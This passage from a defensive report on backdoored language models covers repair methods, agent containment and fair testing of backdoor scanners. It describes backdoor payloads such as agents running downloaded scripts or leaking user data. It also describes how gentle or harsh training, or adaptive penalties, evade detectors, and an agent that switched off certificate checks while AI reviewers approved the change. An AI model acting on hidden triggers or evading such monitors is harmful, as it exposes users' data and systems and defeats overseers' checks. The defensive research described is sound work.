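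DeCNIP, a method from Li, Han and colleagues, removes far less. It searches for text that makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, identifies the neurons most involved, and prunes about 0.1% of all neurons. Across six models, it cut the attack success rate by more than 95% and kept 97% of normal performance on average. A backdoor that worked 70% of the time would then work less than 3.5% of the time. Because the search starts from harmful requests, it may miss a backdoor that quietly leaks customer data during an ordinary task.

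### Planting a second backdoor and removing both

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a backdoor whose trigger they know and train it away, hoping that the unknown one disappears with it. This should work if both backdoors use the same internal machinery. To check, they measured how a trigger changes a model's activations:

$$
\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big]
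$$

Here *h_ℓ(x)* is the activation at layer *ℓ* for prompt *x*, *g(x,t)* is the same prompt with trigger *t* added, and *D* is a set of 50 prompts. The researchers compared the average changes in activation for pairs of triggers, all of which made the model answer harmful requests. From the middle layers onward, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two unusual strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for a string paired with a writing style or a sentence structure. The changes may be similar partly because the triggers lead to similar answers.

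To repair a finished model, the defender fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, paired with harmful answers. Other harmful requests, paired with refusals, preserve the model's safety training. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger, this time paired with refusals.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The last column is a score out of ten for helpfulness on ordinary questions.

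| Unknown trigger | No repair | Training on refusals only | Dummy backdoor | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% | 5.30, 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% | 5.21, 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% | 5.04, 5.19 |

Training only on refusals did much less, so the dummy backdoor accounts for a large part of the effect. The Llama model's helpfulness score didn't fall, but a Mistral model's dropped from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. BEEAR, a rival defence, cut the random string's success rate to 8.1% but left the Llama model almost useless, with a helpfulness score of 1.6.

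Like Li and Kim's method, this one requires the defender to guess the payload. Using a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a real one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads, which would take more compute and might harm the model. They didn't test the method against an attacker who knows about it and builds a backdoor that changes the activations in some other way.

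*Backdoor Collapse* develops a similar idea. It reports that planted backdoors and the unknown one gather in the same region of the model's activations, and that fine-tuning the model to give normal answers then cuts the average attack success rate to 4.4%.

A defender who already knows the trigger doesn't need a dummy. *Simulate and Eliminate* describes fine-tuning that directly overwrites the link between a known trigger and its payload, and adds an extra stage for unknown triggers. An investigation that finds the trigger therefore makes the repair simpler and easier to test.

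### Diluting the backdoor with clean knowledge

Dilution mixes the suspect model with something clean. *Lethe* (2025) trains a second model on a small clean dataset, less than a tenth the size of the original training set, and merges it with the backdoored one. In the simplest kind of merging, each new weight is a weighted average:

$$
\theta_{\text{merged}}=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}+a\,\theta_{\text{clean}}
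$$

Both models can do the ordinary task, so their average should be able to as well, but only the suspect model connects the trigger with the payload. A larger *a* further weakens that connection and any useful skill that only the suspect model had. *Lethe* also supplies harmless information from outside the weights. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) similarly combines a change to the weights with evidence in the prompt that contradicts the backdoor.

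Tong and colleagues replace selected parts of the suspect model with the corresponding parts of another model, choosing parts whose replacement weakens the backdoor without reducing the model's ability much. This avoids retraining but requires a second model with a compatible design. If that model has the same backdoor, perhaps because both were trained on the same poisoned web pages, replacing the parts may not help.

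### The November 2026 reports

On 8 November 2026, Antipov reported on SecurityLab that researchers had found three ways to disable hidden triggers before they activate, cutting attack success from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10% in some tests. One was the pruning method Li and Kim had published in March. Their results support the claim for some models, but the larger Llama model still refused needlessly in 26.5% of tests that included the trigger.

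Another method confines the backdoor during training. The developer adds several specialised blocks to the model, steers the malicious behaviour into one of them, and switches that block off before release. According to Antipov, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests on four model families. This could help a developer that trains on data it doesn't fully trust, but a company that receives a finished model can't use it because training is over.

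The remaining method, also by Li and Kim, repairs poisoned adapters without training. If Δ*W* is the adapter's change to the original weights, the repair removes the directions through which the backdoor seems to act:

$$
\Delta W'=(I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta W\,(I-VV^{\top})
$$

*U* and *V* contain the suspect directions on the output and input sides, and *I* is the matrix that leaves any input unchanged. Fu and Gao reproduced this repair on their 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the attack success rate fell to 0%.

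They then tested whether the backdoor was really gone by fine-tuning the repaired model on five poisoned examples. They did the same with models repaired in other ways and with models that had never been poisoned. The table shows attack success after each pass through the five examples.

| Starting model | Before | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never poisoned | 0% | 0% | 100% |
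| Li and Kim's adapter repair, two versions | 0% | 92–97% | 100% |
| LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| NEEDLE | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| New adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The models differ most after the first pass. Most repaired models relearned the backdoor almost at once, so the repair had left much of it in place. Fu and Gao calculate that a single round of Li and Kim's repair leaves about 55% of the adapter's change, measured by its squared size. By the second pass, even the original model had learned the backdoor, so someone who can slip five poisoned examples into later training is almost as dangerous to a clean model as to a repaired one.

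*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast repair that takes under 20 seconds, and reports success against five attacks on three models. NEEDLE, from *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), protects the directions involved in refusals, because removing the backdoor's direction alone made a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Fu and Gao think NEEDLE failed in their test because a small adapter has so few directions that the backdoor and the useful behaviour overlap.

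Fu and Gao's own repair removes more directions and replaces them with directions from a cleanly trained adapter. On a larger test, attack success after two passes was 43%, about the same as the 42% for a clean adapter. A company that has a clean adapter for the same task could use that instead. An earlier, simpler version of their repair cut attack success to 0% in six model set-ups, but only from 17.5% to 16.2% in a seventh, a model called Spark.

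### Confirming that the backdoor is gone

Even for a tester who knows the trigger, the meaning of a 0% attack success rate depends on the number of prompts. If a trigger fails on all of *n* independent prompts, the highest true success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

$$
1-0.05^{1/n}
$$

That is 22% for 12 prompts, 3% for 99 and 0.3% for 1,000. A defender who has recovered the trigger should therefore test it, and shortened and reworded versions of it, on many prompts. The defender can also repeat Fu and Gao's relearning test on a copy of the repaired model. If the copy relearns the backdoor much faster than a clean model does, the repair left some of the backdoor in place.

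A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't run either test. Repeating the scan that raised the alarm provides some evidence, but the repair may have removed the signs the scanner looks for and left the backdoor working, much as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

A defender could also test the repair method. One person plants several backdoors with different triggers and payloads in a copy of the suspect model, and a colleague who doesn't know what they are repairs it. If the planted backdoors survive, the repair is too weak. If they disappear, the repair works on backdoors of those kinds in that model, though any unknown backdoor may be of another kind. The dummy backdoor used in a repair can't serve as this test, because the defender trained the model specifically to ignore it.

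Published tests don't fully show how well these repairs work against an attacker who prepares for them. Li and Kim, like Iwahana and colleagues, tested their methods against published attacks that weren't designed to evade them. *Plato's Form* (2026), which proposes offering repair as a service, did include adaptive attacks, and reports a better balance between removing backdoors and preserving ability than six rival methods. It also found that its repair did little harm to clean models, so a company could use such a repair as a precaution when it suspects a backdoor but has no proof.

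Li and Kim, Iwahana and colleagues, and Fu and Gao all planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to a backdoor learned in pretraining. A company that doesn't know the trigger can best ensure the backdoor is gone by restoring a checkpoint that predates the poison or retraining on data with a trustworthy history. If it can do neither, it should assume that the repaired model is still poisoned and keep the model away from sensitive data and powerful tools.

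## Limiting what a poisoned model can do in use

Neither clean data nor a clean scan can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed some of the backdoors in the company's own test. Provenance records also don't establish that a model behaves safely, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out. A company therefore has to limit the harm its model could do if poisoned.

Limits on what a poisoned model can do have to be enforced outside the model. A prompt that forbids the model to download programs works only while the model obeys it, and a backdoored model may stop obeying when the trigger appears. The operating system and the network can block an action regardless of what the model writes.

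### Why an agent raises the stakes

A poisoned chatbot only writes text, so it does harm only if someone believes or uses that text. With an agent, software runs the model's output as commands, often while nobody is watching. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that coding agents also inherit the privileges of the developer who runs them, and recommends treating the agents as untrusted code.

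In November 2026 Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). It warns that attackers can hijack coding agents through post-training, using poisoned datasets or checkpoints. Either can lead to remote code execution, meaning the attacker's program runs on the victim's computer. A company would check a dataset and a checkpoint in different ways before using them, but the same limits apply once the agent is running.

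The same week, another Microsoft team planted backdoors in three open-weight models by editing ten or fewer neurons, the small units that make up the network, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). In one demonstration, an agent worked normally on a broken web server for three turns. When the server returned a connection error, the model wrote a command that downloaded a script and ran it with full administrator rights. The script only printed a banner, and it ran inside a test container, a closed-off area of the computer.

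The two larger models wrote the command in 51% to 99.5% of triggered tests, depending on the set-up. These figures do not measure how often a complete attack succeeded. The backdoored version of one model passed 42.05% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 46.59% before the edit, a drop that a buyer could easily overlook. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique. Its researchers say that an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can cause, however few neurons the attacker changed.

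Attackers have already tried to get the same result in a simpler way. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the security company malspark found three models containing an instruction for coding agents to download and run a script when the user typed a common phrase. The instruction was in the chat template, not the weights. The models had been downloaded 482 times by late November, though nobody knows how many people ran one with an agent.

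### Isolation and least privilege

Isolated execution means running the agent's commands in a container or virtual machine that holds only what the task needs. A virtual machine isolates more strongly because it has its own operating system, while a container shares the host's kernel. The company deletes the workspace after each task, so malware left there can't carry over to the next one. If a triggered model deletes every file it can find, the company loses only a copy of one project.

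However, isolation does not protect anything that has to enter or leave the workspace. The agent needs the source code, so a malicious script can read it. The agent's finished work also leaves the workspace and may end up in the company's product.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. A coding agent rarely needs access to the customer database, and an agent that answers questions about invoices usually needs only read-only access to them.

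Some permissions are much more dangerous in combination, such as access to stored user data and access to the web. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, fine-tuned agents to treat ordinary words from a particular field, such as the name of a medicine, as triggers. A triggered agent looked up what it had stored about the user, including name, location and contact details, and sent this to the attacker's server in a request that looked like a web search. The attacker could then use the server's replies to steer the conversation towards any information still missing.

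That leak requires access to the user's stored details and the ability to contact an outside server. Removing either one would stop it, but without the stored details the assistant has to ask users to repeat themselves, and without web access it can't look anything up. A company could split the work between two agents, provided the one with web access never receives the user's details from the other.

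### Lists of commands and destinations

A list of permitted commands is easy to enforce but gives a coding agent's owner limited protection. The agent has to run tests and programs, and any of these can do things its name doesn't suggest. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker supplied a tool that checked whether a code change was well formed, as advertised, and then secretly deleted a system file. A set of hand-written rules for agents let the tool run but refused seven harmless actions, such as running Python scripts and editing source files.

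Lists of allowed commands work better for agents with narrow jobs. An agent that only reads tickets and assigns them to staff needs just a handful of actions, so the company can leave everything else off the list without losing much.

A list of permitted network destinations is more useful for a coding agent, because attacks that download a script or steal data have to contact a server. Blocking the server's address stops every version of the script, which matters because the attacker can rewrite it later, as Hu and colleagues note. Zhang and Pei acknowledge that strict lists of permitted connections reduce exposure to their attack, but say that people who run open-weight models themselves often have no such lists.

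The list of sites the agent can contact should be narrow, since an attacker may be able to post files even on a respectable site that developers use every day. A company can keep its own copies of approved software packages and let the agent contact only that internal store, but developers then have to wait for someone to approve each new package.

### Checking actions before they happen

An automatic checker can judge actions that fixed lists handle badly. Joos and Pradel built one that checks system calls, the requests a program makes to have the operating system open a file, start another program or use the network. It pauses each relevant request before the operating system carries it out. It applies fixed rules to routine requests and uses a separate language model to judge the rest.

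The checker model receives the user's task, the agent's latest action and the agent's stated reason for it. It rates how necessary the request is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary a request seems, the more certain the checker must be that the request is safe. If the checker refuses, the program gets an ordinary "permission denied" error and the agent can continue its other work. The checker saves its decisions so that it doesn't have to judge the same request twice.

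Joos and Pradel tested the checker on 340 attacks, pairing each of 85 malicious goals with four delivery methods: instructions hidden in the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the computer, and tests in the project that attacked the machine when the agent ran them. The checker cut the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%. In runs without attacks, the agent solved 72.94% of its tasks with the checker and 71.47% without it, so the checker did not measurably harm its work. A rival defence stopped about as many attacks, but the agent's task success rate was almost 72 percentage points lower.

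The example of the malicious tool also shows why timing matters. Filters that read only the agent's conversation could not detect the deletion, because the tool reported a normal result. Another defence monitored the computer, detected the deletion and shut down the program, but the file was already gone. A monitor that reacts after each action can limit a long attack, but can only record an attack that takes a single step.

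These results come from agents whose models were not malicious. A poisoned model that tried to download and run a script would make the same kinds of system call, so the checker might well catch it. But a poisoned model would also write the stated reason that the checker reads, and nobody has measured how much that would weaken the protection. The checking model should at least come from a different developer than the agent's model, so the two are less likely to share a backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues had language models judge a poisoned agent's actions, the results ranged from excellent to useless.

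The system can instead require a person to approve risky actions, such as contacting a new site, using a credential, deleting shared files or releasing code. The reviewer needs to see the actual address, file or change, because the agent's description of it may be false. Even then, approval would not have helped with the malicious tool, because its name and description were harmless.

### Short-lived credentials and logs

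Agents often need credentials, such as the tokens that let a program log in to a cloud service or a code repository. Making a token expire after 15 minutes instead of a year limits how long an attacker who steals it can use it. Each token should also give access only to the project the agent is working on.

Recent thefts show that attackers want these tokens, though none involved poisoned models. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*, reports that two malicious releases of Microsoft's software for building agents stole cloud and code-building credentials as soon as Python started. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used AI tools to search GitHub for applications' secret keys. Their agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the victims' organisations.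 An automated attacker may need only a few minutes, so a short token lifetime reduces the damage but does not prevent it. Nor does a short lifetime stop a poisoned agent from misusing a valid token while it works, or a fresh one it receives for its next task.

Logs don't stop an attack, but they may be the only way to identify the trigger. A useful log contains the model's exact version, everything the model read and wrote, and every command, file change, network request and approval. It should also record what programs did on the computer, since the agent's conversation can look normal while a tool deletes files. The company should store the log where the agent can't alter it.

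When an agent does something malicious, the trigger is probably in what the model had just read. Investigators can replay that text to an isolated copy of the model, remove one part at a time and note when the malicious command disappears. They should replay each version many times, because a backdoor may respond to its trigger only some of the time. Once they know the trigger, they can search older logs for it and test whether a repair has worked.

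Someone still has to notice when something goes wrong, and *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* warns that monitoring tools may struggle to spot small data leaks in long exchanges between an agent and its tools. Detailed logs also contain source code, personal data and sometimes passwords, so they need as much protection as the systems they describe.

### A triggered action, step by step

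Suppose a payments company uses a coding agent for 200 small code fixes a day. The agent runs on an open-weight model that a stranger fine-tuned, and the model has a backdoor that activates when the company's name appears in a file path. A developer asks the agent to fix a failing test in the billing software.

The agent opens the test, whose path contains the company's name, and writes a command to download and run a script from an unfamiliar website. If the script runs, it looks for passwords and tokens, sends them to the attacker, and adds a line to the project that downloads the script again whenever someone builds the software. The table shows what each safeguard would do by itself. The times are illustrative, except for the automatic checker, whose figures come from the averages Joos and Pradel measured, 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task.

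| Safeguard | Effect on this attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| List of network destinations | Stops it at the download | Tasks wait when they need a new site or package |
| List of commands | Stops it only if the list excludes the download command | Some legitimate installations fail |
| Human approval of risky actions | Stops it if the reviewer questions the address | About 3 hours of staff time a day |
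| Automatic check of system calls | May stop it, but nobody has tested this with a poisoned model | About 2.6 hours of extra agent time and $0.72 a day |
| Isolated workspace | Lets the script run, but keeps it away from the developer's own files | Set-up work, and no access to other internal systems |
| Least privilege | Lets the script run, but leaves it little to steal | The agent can't make repairs that involve other systems |
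| Short-lived credentials | Allows the theft, but the stolen token soon expires | Long tasks can fail if a token isn't renewed |
| Logs | Only record it | Storage, and more sensitive data to protect |

The figure for human approval is based on one request per repair and one minute to review it. If the company instead required approval for every command, at 30 commands per repair and ten seconds each, its staff would spend almost 17 hours a day on 6,000 requests. They would probably start approving requests without reading them, and the attacker needs only one harmful command to be approved.

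For this attack, the destination list is the most worthwhile defence, since it stops the script before it runs and takes no staff time on most repairs. The blocked request should also raise an alarm, so that someone can take the agent out of service before it meets the trigger again, perhaps in an attack that the list doesn't block.

A different payload would change the ranking. If the backdoor deleted the project's files, the destination list would not help, and the company would depend on the isolated workspace and its backups. If the script added its line to the project and that line reached the shared code, deleting the workspace would not remove it. Someone would have to notice the line earlier, in the proposed change, where it might look like a normal set-up step.

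### What these limits cannot stop

An agent can do harm using only actions that its job requires. A coding agent has to write code, so no list of commands or destinations can separate a sound repair from one with a security flaw. Mada's backdoored models fixed vulnerabilities correctly in every project, but in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also added one unnecessary line. That line only wrote a message to a log, but a model could add a harmful line in the same way, in a repair that otherwise does what the developer asked for.

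The company can treat the agent's code like code from a stranger, having a person read every change and separate software check for known flaws. An AI reviewer is a doubtful substitute for that person. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an experiment with a coding agent that rewrites its own instructions to score better on test tasks. The researchers poisoned the tasks so that the agent scored better if it stopped checking certificates, which prove that a website is genuine. In both poisoned runs, the agent added an instruction to switch off the check within four rounds. Three AI reviewers approved the change, and they raised objections about complexity and testing but not security. The agent's weights didn't change, but the same mistake by reviewers would be just as serious with a poisoned model.

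Biased advice is even harder to contain, because it does harm without the model taking any action. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a finance chief asks an AI assistant to compare cloud suppliers and signs a contract worth millions on its recommendation, unaware that an attacker has tampered with the assistant's memory. A bias in the model's weights could lead to the same result.

*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) shows one way such a bias could arise. Poisoned fine-tuning data taught agents to consult a tool that the attacker controlled, though at first they did so in at most 0.2% of tests. Because the tool gave correct answers, reinforcement learning rewarded the agents for using it, and the rate rose to between 40% and 98% on tasks like those in training and between 13% and 30% on others. The tool's answers could also give the model a preference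 for a brand that persisted even when the model called no tools.

Ordinary guardrail models did not flag this process, and when language models audited the behaviour, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct. Limiting network destinations during training as well as afterwards would probably have kept the agents from reaching the attacker's tool. Once a model has learned the preference, its owner can only treat the model's advice as one opinion. For an expensive decision, that means asking another developer's model and having a person check the prices and claims at their source.

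## Testing a security product before buying it

Companies sell many of the checks and limits described so far. A vendor's test scores are weak evidence that a product will work for a particular buyer, because the vendor chose the backdoors, the models and the clean examples. Buyers can get better evidence by planting harmless backdoors in some models, mixing these with clean models and seeing which ones the product flags.

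### Matching the product to the threat

The buyer should first write down the threat in one sentence, such as "a coding model we download from a stranger might run an attacker's script when it sees our company's name". This sentence specifies how the attack gets in, what triggers it and what it does. A malware scanner would pass that model, and a training-data filter would have nothing to inspect. A backdoor scanner might detect the backdoor before anyone uses the model, and a monitor on the agent's computer might stop the script later.

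| Product | What it inspects | Access it needs | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | Training examples | The dataset, before training | Whether a model trained elsewhere is poisoned |
| File scanner | Code in model files | The files | What the weights have learned |
| Backdoor scanner | Weights, activations or outputs | The weights or token probabilities, and sometimes a clean original | That a model has no backdoor of a kind the scanner doesn't look for |
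| Prompt filter | Each input as it arrives | Live traffic, and sometimes the model's activations | Whether a model is poisoned before the trigger arrives |
| Agent monitor | Commands and connections | The agent's computer or network | Whether the agent's code or advice is sound |
| Removal tool | The weights, which it changes | All the weights, and usually clean examples | That an unknown backdoor is gone |

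Vendors should state the access their products need as plainly as researchers do. The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues needs the model's files, and the audit from Sun and colleagues needs token probabilities, so a company that rents a model through a service that returns only text could use neither.

Product descriptions can leave it unclear whether a detector finds poisoned models or prompts that contain a trigger. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector that its developers tested on 75 backdoored adapters, but it flags prompts rather than adapters. This is useful while a model is running, but a buyer can't use it to decide whether to accept an adapter whose trigger nobody has typed yet.

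### What public benchmarks offer

Public benchmarks come with ready-made attacks, which saves the buyer work. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on six language models, and its code and data are public. Five of the attacks poison fine-tuning data, using triggers such as a single word, a topic or several words spread across the prompt. The others edit weights, change activations or plant a false reasoning step in the prompt.

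The benchmark also covers seven defences, most of which try to suppress a backdoor rather than detect a poisoned model. A vendor could truthfully quote a defence's result against one kind of backdoor and omit a worse result against another. On a Llama 2 model that refused harmless requests when triggered, the best defence, CleanGen, cut the average attack success rate from 84% to 0.09%. When the trigger instead made the model answer harmful requests, the rate was still 42% with CleanGen and between 83% and 86% with five other defences.

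Those five defences may have had almost no effect on harmful requests. The paper's defence results give an average of 96% without any defence, but that average and the five figures behind it are identical to the paper's results for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text. Elsewhere the paper gives 84% for harmful requests on the same model. A buyer should check the figure measured without a defence as carefully as the one measured with it.

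Some benchmark backdoors barely work. *BackdoorLLM* includes an attack that uses a year as its trigger and was meant to change the tone of Llama 2's answers, but it succeeded in only 5% of tests that included the trigger. A scanner that doesn't flag this model has missed a backdoor that rarely works.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, which the models don't admit to when asked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 13 of these models checked, only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an ordinary model. A buyer who skipped this check could blame a scanner for missing behaviour that a model hardly showed.

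*ELBA-Bench* (2025) covers attacks that train only a small part of a model and attacks that need no fine-tuning. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent collection, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion weights. Their triggers include words, phrases, a writing style and the name of the person being discussed. Vendors can download all these collections too, and may have tuned their products on them, so a buyer also needs models that nobody outside the trial has seen.

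### Why published detection rates can mislead

Researchers often test detectors on backdoors made with ordinary training settings, but an attacker can choose other settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this affects detection, starting with a standard set of 140 models, half of them backdoored. The detector PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones, while DBS caught 69% and wrongly flagged 17%. A third detector, which classifies models by statistics of their weights, caught 69% and flagged no clean models.

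The researchers then planted their own backdoors at three training strengths. The ordinary version had poison in 3% of its examples. The gentle version had poison in only 0.5% and used a lower learning rate, and training stopped as soon as the backdoor worked 70% of the time. The harsh version used five times the ordinary learning rate and 200 passes through the data.

Gentle and harsh training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the worst case, a change in training strength cut the weight classifier's detection rate from 100% to 0%. The attacker gave up little, since every type of backdoor still worked at least 74% of the time on average and the models' ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

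PICCOLO and DBS search for text that acts as a trigger. If the backdoor was trained gently, the search can try the right words and still fail to flag them, because their effect on the model is too weak. Harsh training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so close guesses no longer help the search find it.

Yan and colleagues used one small model that sorts text into two classes, so their percentages may not apply to scanners for chatbots. Tests on larger models gave similar results in TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes four detectors that perfectly separated clean from backdoored language models when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, the worst result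 was close to random guessing. Each test used only 12 models. In an earlier test on question-answering models, though, weaker backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

A test can also give the detector help that a buyer wouldn't have. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens as triggers and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. This method found the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had added that trigger to the list themselves. A real defender could try every token in the vocabulary, but not every phrase. Three methods that had to construct the trigger themselves never found it.

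### Building a fair trial

The buyer or an independent tester should make the test models and not tell the vendor which ones contain backdoors. The plan below is for testing a backdoor scanner, and its numbers are illustrative. To test other products, the tester would plant harmless examples in a dataset, triggers in prompts or unnecessary actions in an agent's work.

| Test models | Number | What they measure |
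|---|---|---|
| Clean, trained in the same way as the poisoned ones | 60 | Whether the scanner reacts to poison or merely to fine-tuning |
| Clean, trained in other ways | 240 | False alarms on the variety of models the buyer will scan |
| Poisoned, with four kinds of trigger at three training strengths | 60 | Which backdoors the scanner misses |
| Poisoned by someone trying to evade the scanner | 20 | How the scanner does against a prepared attacker |

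The tester fine-tunes two copies of the same model on the same ordinary examples and adds poisoned examples to the training data of only one. If all the poisoned models came from one source and all the clean ones from another, a scanner could score well by recognising the source. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean control of this kind for every configuration in their collection.

The clean models used in the test also need to vary in how they were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that compares a suspect model's weights with those of several clean models. The scanner wrongly flagged two of six clean models that came from a different training recipe. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, but a buyer who tested only one recipe would have missed the problem.

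The triggers could be a rare string, an ordinary phrase, a topic and a writing style. The payload should be harmless, such as making the model switch to French, give a fixed nonsense answer or call the buyer's own test server for no reason. The tester should use several payloads, because some scanners depend on the wording being nearly the same every time. Some models should also contain decoys, odd phrases that appear often in training but don't change the model's behaviour. Khilar used decoys to check that the scanner wasn't just reacting to any unusual prefix.

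Before the trial, the tester measures how often each backdoor works with and without its trigger. Models with weak backdoors can stay in the test, but the tester should report their results separately. The tester should also label the test models clearly and keep them on isolated machines, so that nobody puts one into a product by mistake.

TrojAI's use of a hidden test set is a good example to follow. The US standards institute NIST ran each team's detector on its own machines, inside a container and a virtual machine with no network access. Teams received some models to practise on, but NIST withheld a test set and, in most rounds, a further holdout set. In one round with image classifiers, a team's early detectors did very well on the released models and poorly on the hidden ones.

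The vendor should get only a few practice models and one attempt at the final test. Some later TrojAI rounds released just one clean and one poisoned model. If a product runs only in the vendor's cloud, the buyer can't stop the vendor's staff from examining the models by hand, so each test model can be used in only one trial.

The vendor should also get only the access it would have in normal use. Reese and colleagues explain that detection is much easier when all the test models are fine-tuned from one known original, because a detector can examine what changed. Few buyers can afford to train language models from scratch for a trial, but they can withhold the original model from the vendor if it wouldn't be available in normal use.

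Someone who knows roughly how the product works should try to defeat it with an attack the vendor hasn't seen. Khilar's scanner identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for anything that raised the scanner's score. The scanner didn't identify the trigger in any of them, although all eight backdoors still worked every time. These models had well under a billion weights, but a vendor of a larger scanner should be able to show results from the same kind of test.

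The buyer and vendor should agree on the product's settings and the pass mark in writing before the trial. Otherwise the vendor can adjust the alarm threshold until the results look good.

### Counting misses, false alarms and time

An average detection rate can hide a kind of backdoor that the product always misses, so the buyer should count misses separately for each trigger, payload and training strength. A scan that crashes or gives no verdict on a poisoned model counts as a miss.

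Small trials can expose a bad product but can't confirm a very low false positive rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a scanner would have to check about 300 clean models without a false alarm, which is why the plan above includes so many. A scanner that catches all 20 similar backdoors in a trial could still miss 14% of such backdoors in the long run.

The trial should also measure delay. One machine would scan the 380 models in the plan in about 32 hours if each took five minutes, but would need more than ten days if each took 40. A 40-minute scan hardly matters to a company that accepts one model a week, but a prompt filter that adds two seconds to every answer may drive users away.

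The time staff spend on an alarm depends on what it contains. If the product names a suspected trigger, a reviewer can try it on the suspect model and on a related clean model. A string that makes both models misbehave is probably a general weakness rather than a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that clean models often have such weaknesses, which they call natural trojans, and that these caused many false alarms. If the product gives only a risk score, the reviewer has to investigate from scratch. During the trial, the buyer should have its own staff handle the alarms and record how long the work takes.

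For removal tools, TrojAI combined two results in a single score called fidelity:

$$
\text{Fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}
$$

The score multiplies the proportional cut in the attack success rate (*A*) by the proportion of accuracy on ordinary tasks (*C*) that the model keeps. A tool that cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 80% to 72% scores 0.81. A tool that leaves accuracy unchanged but cuts attack success only to 17.1% gets the same score, so a buyer should ask for the attack success and accuracy figures separately.

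### False alarms when poisoned models are rare

About half of TrojAI's 19,264 models were poisoned, which is sensible for comparing detectors but much higher than a buyer should expect in practice. If *q* is the share of models that are poisoned, *T* the true positive rate and *F* the false positive rate, the number of clean models flagged for each poisoned one is

$$
\frac{(1-q)\,F}{q\,T}
$$

Suppose one model in 10,000 is poisoned, and a scanner flags 90% of poisoned models and 1% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag about 100 clean ones and, on average, 0.9 poisoned ones, so a flagged model would have less than a 1% chance of being poisoned.

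Nobody knows the real share of poisoned models, so the table uses several possible values. The last column includes a second check, assumed to have the same error rates as the first and to make its mistakes independently. All the figures are illustrative.

| Share of models poisoned | Poisoned models flagged, per 10,000 scanned | Clean models flagged | Clean per poisoned, one check | Clean per poisoned, two checks |
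|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 111 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 11 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

If a specialist needs four hours to investigate each flagged model, the scanner in the first row would create about 400 hours of work per 10,000 models. Applying the second check to the flagged models would reduce this to about seven hours, which makes the tool usable even when poisoning is that rare. But the two checks together catch 81% of poisoned models, compared with 90% for the scanner alone.

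The second check should work differently from the first, because if it repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 62 clean models would remain flagged for each poisoned one. Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

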